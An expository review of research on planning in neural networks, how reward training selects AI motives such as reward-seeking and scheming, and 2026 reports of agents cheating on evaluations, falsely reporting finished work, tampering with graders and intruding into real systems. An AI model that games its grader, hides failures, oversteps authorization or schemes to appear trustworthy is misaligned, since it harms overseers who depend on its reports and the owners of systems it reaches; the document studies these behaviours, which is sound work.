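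Selection favoured the desire for sex because sex often led to children, but the desire did not become a desire to reproduce. People's use of contraception is good evidence for this, since it lets them satisfy the desire without having children.

Contraception is weak evidence that people act against their own fitness, because parents may use it to space births, which may make their children healthier and more likely to survive. Choosing never to have children is stronger evidence, unless the choice helps relatives raise enough additional children to make up for it. Many people also want children as an end in itself, so reproduction can be one of their goals without governing the others.

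None of this settles whether human goals are consistent with one another. A medical student might want two children, a career as a surgeon and plenty of time with her partner. She gives each a steady weight, and uses contraception until she finishes her training because she has worked out that waiting best serves all three together. Her neighbour might use the same contraceptive but value a career far above children after a good day at work and far below them after visiting a friend's baby. Both have separated sex from reproduction equally well, but only the student's choices fit a single ranking.

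To tell them apart, a psychologist would have to examine how each trades children against work, money and time, and whether those trades stay the same when an irrelevant option appears. People often fail such tests. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe violations of economic rationality in humans as well documented. Many of the human experiments compared groups that were probably in the same state, so hunger is a less likely explanation for these violations than for those of the starlings and jays.

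## Whether trained networks plan or rely on heuristics

Researchers have found planning in some networks that nobody built to search, heuristics in others, and sometimes both in the same network. They can look for planning directly because they can read and change every internal value in an artificial network, whereas biologists have to infer it from an animal's behaviour and a few recordings.

### How to test for a plan

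A network's activations are the numbers its parts pass to one another as it works. Researchers record them and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the network's move five steps later. If the probe predicts much better than one that is given only the network's input, the activations contain information about what the network will do.

Even if a probe can predict a network's future actions from its activations, the network may not be using that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. Researchers therefore also change the activations that seem to hold a plan and check whether the network's actions change to match.

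A network might pass this test and still follow a stored route without evaluating it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

Bush and colleagues applied this standard to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million steps of play and, like the Atari-playing DQN, had no built-in model of the game. But it ran three rounds of computation before each move and carried its activations over to the next move.

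The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

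To check that the network followed these routes, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally took the short path. They then altered its activations to mark the short path as unused and to point the player towards the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, it solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, the same method made the network move a box by the longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

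Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the planning to the weights. Some weights encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a world model. These weights extend a route one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase it, which lets another route form. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

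The network stores its routes in 59 channels, grids of activations that match the squares of the board. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Four other networks, trained separately, contained similar mechanisms.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its internal measure of a good route differs slightly from its reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points during training, but the network's values along a route do not fall as the route gets longer. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects box and target first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

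The Sokoban network is the clearest case of a trained network that plans, but the setup favours planning because mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent and the network's layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment less suited to it.

### Chess moves found and then overridden

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The network can also choose a move without the search program, by running its layers once from input to output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that on difficult puzzles this choice depends partly on activations that represent later moves. That study followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior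 of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each of its layers. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the winning move, but the final layer gave a different one. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind and 23,601 that the network solved. In the unsolved puzzles, probes could still identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved ones.

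The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the failed puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered its activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 it had previously solved. Playing safe is a good heuristic in most positions, but in these puzzles it overrode a correct plan. Similarly, overtrained rats can press a lever out of habit while still knowing what it produces.

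Leela is weaker evidence for the planning claim than the Sokoban network because its training partly taught it to imitate a planner. Leela's network learned to predict which moves the search program would examine most, while the Sokoban network learned only from reward.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Studies from 2026 found that language models can prepare for a word before they write it, but differ on how common this is. They follow up a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

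Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. A simple case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Suppressing the activations for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Amplifying them where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

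The same models planned much less in rhyming couplets. Changing the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line often changed the final rhyme in the larger models, but the words in between did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report more planning in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, altering activations at the end of a couplet's first line to favour a different rhyme. The models usually switched to the new rhyme. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and let each model complete what was left. The models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they had the original one in unaltered couplets, so they had adapted the middle of the line to the new rhyme.

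*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the information they hold about a coming rhyme. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially, in up to 63% of attempts. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, kept relying on the last word of the first line.

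These results are compatible if most models keep the rhyme sound available and use it mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen observed this in Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues examined one model in detail and found that the parts that carry the rhyme had most of their effect late in the line. A model like this could prepare a short phrase such as "in the night" without planning the whole line. Claude's "rabbit" and Gemma-3-27B's use of the line break suggest that some models commit to a rhyme earlier.

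### Heuristics in arithmetic and mazes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models do arithmetic by combining many such heuristics, each responding to some feature of the numbers.

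*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives a similar account of how models compare measurements. With 900 grams and 2 kilograms, for example, a cue based on the numbers favours 900 grams, while a cue based on the units favours 2 kilograms. The paper cautions that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. A combination of heuristics can predict a model's answers even if the model computes them differently.

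These findings weaken the compression argument for the planning claim, because training produced a collection of heuristics even though adding column by column is a compact, general method. They do not directly contradict the planning claim itself, since arithmetic does not require choosing between courses of action.

Mazes test planning more directly, because a network has to choose a route. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese. They found that it pursued several goals, depending on context. Eleven of its channels tracked the cheese, and changing a single activation could redirect the network.

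In a maze, a language model was also sometimes drawn to an object it didn't need. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was given a text map of a maze and told to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

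Some of the model's other mistakes may come from an inaccurate map. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. In mazes without keys, an average of about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. A planner with an inaccurate map could make the same mistakes.

### Planning within one pass and planning in writing

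GPT-OSS-20B wrote out its reasoning before each move, so Arghal and colleagues could compare its activations before and after the reasoning. Their best probe predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model therefore had some information about its route before it wrote anything. But altering single layers at the points where the researchers had read this information did not change the model's moves, so they did not show that the model was using it.

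A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before producing the next token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that longer chains of reasoning have to pass through the text the model writes, which becomes input for the next pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three minutes. That length had been doubling roughly every year, though the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

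A model is planning if it writes down two courses of action, predicts where each would lead and chooses the better one, even if it relies on heuristics to produce each word. But the text may not determine the choice. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had been nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. A written plan can therefore be tested in a similar way to an internal one, by changing the plan and seeing whether the action changes.

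### When networks learn to plan

In Sokoban, planning increased with training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans could be decoded most accurately with probes also improved the most when given extra computation time.

Larger size also helps models plan, but it is not sufficient. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger Qwen-3 models, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in larger models generally. But Gemma-3-27B used its representation of the rhyme at the line break, while a Llama model more than twice as large did not.

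The effect of task difficulty is less clear. Planning is more useful on harder tasks but also harder to learn, which may be why Qwen-3 planned for "an accountant" but hardly at all for a whole line of verse. None of these studies trained matching networks on easier and harder versions of the same task, which would test the effect more directly.

Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning task by task, after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their errors. They also suggest that reinforcement learning encourages looking ahead more than predicting existing text does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

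The Sokoban network shows that training can produce a planner that nobody designed, as the planning claim predicts. But even capable networks often use both planning and heuristics to choose their outputs, as in the chess and language results.

A network can also plan without having a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic's researchers inserted the activations for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time, often rewording the line to make it fit. The word was its target for that line only. GPT-OSS-20B likewise moves toward whichever square the prompt marks as the goal. The Sokoban network pursues the same aim in every level, but it was trained only on that aim.

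## Which motives reward training selects

Unlike the developers of the Sokoban network, developers of AI agents reward many kinds of work and grade it in several ways, so many motives could lead to high scores. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed a method for working out which motives such training would favour.

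### How a motive gains influence

Their basic unit is a pattern of computation inside an AI that affects its actions. In a cleaning robot, for example, one pattern might trigger a grabbing movement whenever trash appears in the middle of the robot's view. A pattern has more influence if it changes the robot's actions more, or in more situations. A researcher could estimate this influence by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the robot's behaviour changed. Training selects a pattern if the behaviour it causes leads to an increase in the pattern's influence.

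Some of these patterns are motives. A motive for X pushes the AI towards actions it expects to bring about X. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word broadly, so X could be power over the world in ten years or a closing bracket after every opening one. They ascribe motives only to predict behaviour, as Dennett does with goals, and don't claim that the network has a separate part that represents X. They admit that any behaviour fits some collection of motives, much as any behaviour maximizes some utility function. They see this as an advantage, because their model can cover both goal-directed and rote behaviour.

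The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus an automated judge's rating. When the agent's code earns a higher reward, training strengthens the patterns that produced that code. Those patterns then have more influence on what the agent does after release, which could eventually lead to other things, such as long-term power.

To judge how well a motive would do, we can locate its target in this chain of causes and check whether pursuing it would also raise the reward. Pursuing a motive to pass tests would raise it. So would pursuing a motive to see a high reward recorded in the log files, as long as the agent could raise the recorded number only by writing code that scores well. If the agent learned to edit the log directly, and training did not use the log, the motive would no longer help the agent to be selected. A motive that does well in a weak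 agent can therefore do badly in a more capable one.

### Three kinds of motive with the same score

Suppose a coding exercise has ten tests, one of which is faulty and fails correct code. A judge gives correct, plainly described code 8 points out of 10, but gives the full 10 if the agent exaggerates how good the code is. An agent that wants only to write correct code and describe it honestly earns 9 points from the tests and 8 from the judge, or 17 out of a possible 20. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn all 20.

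A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that directly leads to selection, such as reward. It works out that satisfying the faulty test and exaggerating will increase its reward, so it does both and earns 20. A schemer wants something that being selected would help it get later, such as long-term power, so it does the same and also earns 20. A mixture of motives, such as wanting to pass every test and wanting to please the judge, could also earn 20, even though neither motive concerns reward or power.

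More training on such exercises would not favor any of the three, because they earn equal rewards. The agent with honest motives does worse because the reward is flawed. Developers can help it by correcting the tests, or by changing the instructions during training so that following them also earns the full reward.

The three kinds of agent could behave differently if developers offered them reward for doing something undesirable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an "honest test", in which developers give an AI real control over its own reward in an isolated setting and tell it so. An AI that wants only its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if developers then won't release it. An AI that wants influence after release should leave the reward alone, and so should a schemer. The test works only if the AI believes the developers.

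Schemers do not always reach the highest score, because a schemer might mistake a test for a real chance to take power, and developers could then train away its tendency to scheme. Scheming also does not require a single goal. Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but it has done so to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to remain harmless in others. It may care about both in every context, but Mallen and Shlegeris think people are too quick to infer one long-term goal from scheming.

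### What favours one motive over another

When several motives score equally well, other factors determine which is most likely. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it to fit the evidence. Suppose a mixture was four times as likely as reward-seeking at the start. If both earn 20 on every exercise, the mixture remains four times as likely. The honest motive earns 17, so it becomes less likely relative to the other two, but it could still end up with the most influence if it started far ahead and training ended early.

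Training on human text makes some motives more likely than others before reinforcement learning begins. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have increased their reward. Reinforcement learning could not strengthen behaviour that never occurred, so these models still act much as they did before it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of the earlier training to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. Developers can also make the motives they intend more likely by describing them to the model.

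Simplicity favours a single goal that applies everywhere, because it may take up fewer of the network's weights than a separate motive for each context. This makes both fitness-seekers and schemers more likely. Some writers argue that scheming is likely because many different long-term goals would lead to it. A reader of the essay replied that the number of such goals doesn't show this without an account of which networks training tends to find.

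Pressure for speed favours mixtures of motives, since a narrow motive can trigger an action without any reasoning about rewards. Schemers are probably the slowest, because they also have to work out how a good score serves their long-term goal, though they could reduce the delay by relying on stored responses for routine work. Redwood Research adds that a schemer needs some way of recognizing when to stop pursuing reward. If no occasion to stop arises during training, the circuitry for recognizing one may degrade, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker.

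Testing before release also selects among motives. Developers examine a model using checks that were not part of its training reward, and may retrain it or decide not to release it. This selects against an AI that openly chases reward. Good tests favour the motives that developers intended, but poor tests may favour schemers and other AIs that want to be released, because they have a reason to look trustworthy.

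### One general motive or many narrow ones

Varied training can also favor a general motive to score well over a mixture of narrow motives. Suppose developers use 200 kinds of exercise, each with a different flaw in its scoring. An AI with a mixture would need a separate motive to exploit each flaw, and none of them would help with a 201st kind. If an AI with the general motive understood how the new exercise was scored, it could use that knowledge immediately. It would earn a higher reward, and training would strengthen the motive. Each new kind of exercise would strengthen the general motive again, whereas a narrow motive would be strengthened only by its own kind.

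This is Mallen and Shlegeris's main reason to expect general motives. They compare it with how language models learn patterns that apply to many texts instead of memorizing each one. A reader pointed out that larger models also memorize a larger share of their training text word for word, which is more like a mixture of the two.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect mixtures because those 200 kinds of exercise might use only two kinds of scoring, tests and a fixed judge. Two motives would then be enough to earn the highest reward, and a general motive would have no advantage. They think it highly plausible that real training has little enough variety for a few motives to be enough, or almost enough. On their view, an AI could learn to work in hundreds of subjects without acquiring a general motive if only a few different things earned reward.

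Selection can also maintain opposing tendencies. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a population of copies of an agent. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing a task or following a rule of conduct, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the task is the rewarded choice in 80% of generations, and let p be the share of copies that choose it. Apart from a constant, the population's long-run growth rate is

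0.8 × log(p) + 0.2 × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p = 0.8. Each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, whereas a copy that always chose the task would succeed 80% of the time. But if every copy always chose the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct.

This danger does not arise in gradient descent, because one bad round does not delete the network. Training for the highest average reward would favour always choosing the task. The model may apply better when developers and users copy some agents and discard others. An environment that rewards only completed tasks favours agents that ignore conduct, and this simpler result carries over more easily.

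Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might examine and revise its own motives, perhaps making a mixed set more unified. Mallen has since agreed that reflection might be the most important influence on AI motives. The model also works poorly if the order of events in training matters a lot. For example, an AI that developers catch cheating early might never try a subtler form of cheating that would have earned more reward.

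### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens context-dependent computations and does not become the system's goal. For example, a person might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so training strengthens tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away.

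Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing the button even if it later learns what the button does, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. The robot would also have a reason not to press it, since rewarding itself for pressing would make it care about the button and put away less trash.

Turner argues that if training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as redness in the maze where every training door was red. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without making fitness the aim of human desires, as people's use of contraception shows. Selecting for something therefore does not guarantee agents that seek it, but this comparison doesn't establish how likely reward-seeking agents are when training starts with a language model that already has a concept of reward.

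Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner predicts that generally intelligent AIs will care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive, and mentions two cases that could turn out differently. First, thoughts about reward might grow stronger if they helped with many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Second, Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts with a language model. Both cases apply to today's AI agents, so the prediction is weakest for them.

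Mallen and Shlegeris can accept Turner's account of how reward works, since context-dependent tendencies are one form of the mixture of motives they describe. They disagree with Turner about what happens as training becomes more varied, which is an empirical question.

### A test for reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on what they think a grader wants. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, collaborated on the work. The method resembles outcome devaluation. They changed what a model believed about the value of an action and then checked whether its behaviour changed.

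They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward coding style A while OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. For the other, the preferences were the opposite way round. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used style A:

grader gap = rate of A when the grader rewards A − rate of A when the grader rewards B

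For example, if one copy used style A in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. In other versions of the test, the grader's preference conflicted with the user's or with an invented European regulation.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, but the gap stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish the task. Late in training, whether it kept its promise depended much more than earlier on what it believed the grader rewarded.

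The method also gave sensible results for models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring, compared with 33 for the original model.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to what earns reward, even when that conflicts with what its developers want. In one case, a model asked for a random odd number saw a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. That is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal. A mixture of motives that included pleasing graders could also produce a large gap.

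### What AI agents pursued in 2026

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and reported that they had finished. One model used a script to set up new computers and didn't mention that the script had failed. Another, asked to merge several solutions, didn't clearly point out that one of them got its good results by cheating.

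The researcher suspects that the models have a fairly general tendency to seek the appearance of success, along with various narrower tendencies, and that a mixture of motives produces most of the behaviour. The likely cause is training on work that graders could not check properly. Two details fit this interpretation. The models usually admitted the problem as soon as someone asked directly, though an agent devoted to looking successful would have reason not to. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it ran out of room for more text, which a narrow habit could explain if exceeding the limit had lowered its reward in training.

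These are one researcher's observations, made without a controlled comparison and mostly on tasks near the limit of what the models could do. The researcher thought it about 70% likely that the problem would be much smaller within a year on similar work, but expected it to persist on tasks whose results even experts find hard to judge.

More systematic tests show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or meeting a goal in a way that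 defeated its purpose. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a file another team was still using.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reported that the institute found no link between cheating and capability and suspects that training methods are responsible.

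Cheating rates alone do not reveal a model's motive. A high rate could come from reward-seeking or from a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Developers want a low rate, but a schemer that recognized that it was being tested would also cheat rarely. The differences between models do suggest that making agents more capable does not inevitably lead to cheating.

Cheating also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Reward-seeking could explain this, because the agents had learned that cheating worked. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected,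 which a reward-seeker would have little reason to do. A tendency to imitate teammates explains both results.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models pursued the exercise recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

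The models differed in how readily they stopped. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorization. A third model stopped on its own once it realized the systems were real, though it continued in most of the replays. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

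These incidents fit a strong motive to complete the assigned task, combined with weaker motives to avoid harm and respect limits. A reward-seeker might have acted the same way, since completing the exercise would also have scored well. The behaviour fits scheming less well, because the models took large risks to complete an exercise and did not hide what they had done.

Reward-seeking better explains much of what happened in an OpenAI evaluation that summer. Brennan and colleagues summarize an independent investigation of about 1,200 agents, some 700 of which took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. But some agents refused to take part, and some helped others without benefiting themselves, which suggests they had other motives too.

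METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overstepping limits and deception. Deception alone is not good evidence of a long-term goal, because an agent that wants only to be judged successful on its current task also has reason to hide a shortcut.

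## Whether greater capability brings greater coherence

Training may leave an AI with a mixture of motives, but Habryka suggested that reflection might make them more unified. Omohundro had argued for this in detail in 2008, whereas Sohl-Dickstein expects more intelligent systems to be less coherent. Researchers have since measured several kinds of consistency in AI models, and the results depend heavily on the kind measured.

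### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that self-improving systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as utility functions. When a system can rewrite its own software, a change that makes it learn faster will help it from then on, but one that accidentally alters its goal could make it work against its present goal for just as long. The system therefore has a reason to understand itself before it changes anything. It should also state its goals exactly, so that when its future versions rewrite themselves, those changes still serve the goals it has now.

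Realistic systems have conflicting goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each. A utility function sets those weights. Without one, the robot could waste resources in the ways the money-pump argument describes.

One objection to that argument is that natural selection acts only against losses that occur. Omohundro replies that a self-improving AI could search its own design for every inconsistency that might ever hurt it, and would have an incentive to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". How many inconsistencies this condition exempts depends on the system. A program that keeps its goals in a short file could correct them easily, but a neural network has no such file, and changing one of its motives without disturbing the others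 may be difficult even for a very capable network.

### Whose goals would win

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish some goal, so he assumes that the system already has a goal for its improvements to serve. A system with mixed motives may have no such overall goal. Omohundro accepts that conflict between individually rational parts can make a system irrational as a whole, but this does not settle which part's goals the whole system would adopt.

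A robot might have separate motives for chess and checkers, each controlling it for part of the day. Out of ten hours, it spends three on chess, three on checkers, and four clearing away one game to set up the other. If a fixed timetable would save those four hours, five hours of each game would satisfy both motives better, but so would six hours of one and four of the other. The wasted time gives the robot a reason to adopt a timetable but doesn't determine which one.

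The robot might also end the conflict without a compromise. If it became able to rewrite itself while the chess motive was in control, it could delete the checkers motive and play chess for all ten hours. Omohundro argues that systems will protect their utility functions from change, because a changed system would stop serving the original goals. The same reasoning applies to each motive in a mixture, so the goals that survive could depend on which motive was in control when the system became able to rewrite itself.

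A narrow motive, such as wanting to please a judge only while writing code, would give an AI no reason to reorganize the rest of its behaviour. A motive that concerns the distant future does give it a reason, since inconsistency now could reduce what it achieves later. Reflection would therefore probably strengthen far-sighted motives at the expense of narrow ones, provided the system already had some far-sighted motives.

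### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the opposite view in 2023 with a small survey. The 14 participants all had or were studying for a doctorate, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis.

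The question about coherence covered how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour matched a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the rankings. Within each category, entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. The raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

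These ratings are opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that people may understand less of what an intelligent animal is doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because its aims are harder to guess. The question also combined having a simple goal with being consistent. Someone who gives steady weights to family, work and friends satisfies the unity claim, but a rater might still judge that person less coherent than a thermostat.

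A less coherent system could also be more effective if it has enough total capability. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently would have 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that applies 30% coherently would have 30.

### Dividing errors into bias and variance

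Sohl-Dickstein later worked with colleagues on a more objective measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The study's main measure, error incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

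error incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose two models repeatedly estimate the height of a tower that is 100 metres tall. Each gives one of two answers, equally often.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 106 or 112 | 9² = 81 | 3² = 9 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Second | 94 or 112 | 3² = 9 | 9² = 81 | 90 | 0.9 |

Both models miss by 6 metres half the time and by 12 metres the other half, so their total error is the same. The first always misses in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues compare this to an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and they compare errors like the second model's to industrial accidents.

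Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If each model averaged nine independent estimates, the second model's error would fall from 90 to 18, but the first model's would fall only to 82. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. An agent acting in the world often cannot use this method, because actions such as deleting a file cannot be averaged.

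### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, coding tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question or task. For code, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. An agent that always fails the same two of ten tests has an error incoherence of 0, while one that fails a new random pair each time has an error incoherence of 0.8.

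Error incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the answers to each question by length of reasoning. The half with longer reasoning had more variable errors but similar accuracy. A critic replied that a long chain of reasoning could justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which would be a property of the question rather than the model. Telling models to reason more, by contrast, slightly reduced error incoherence in most of them.

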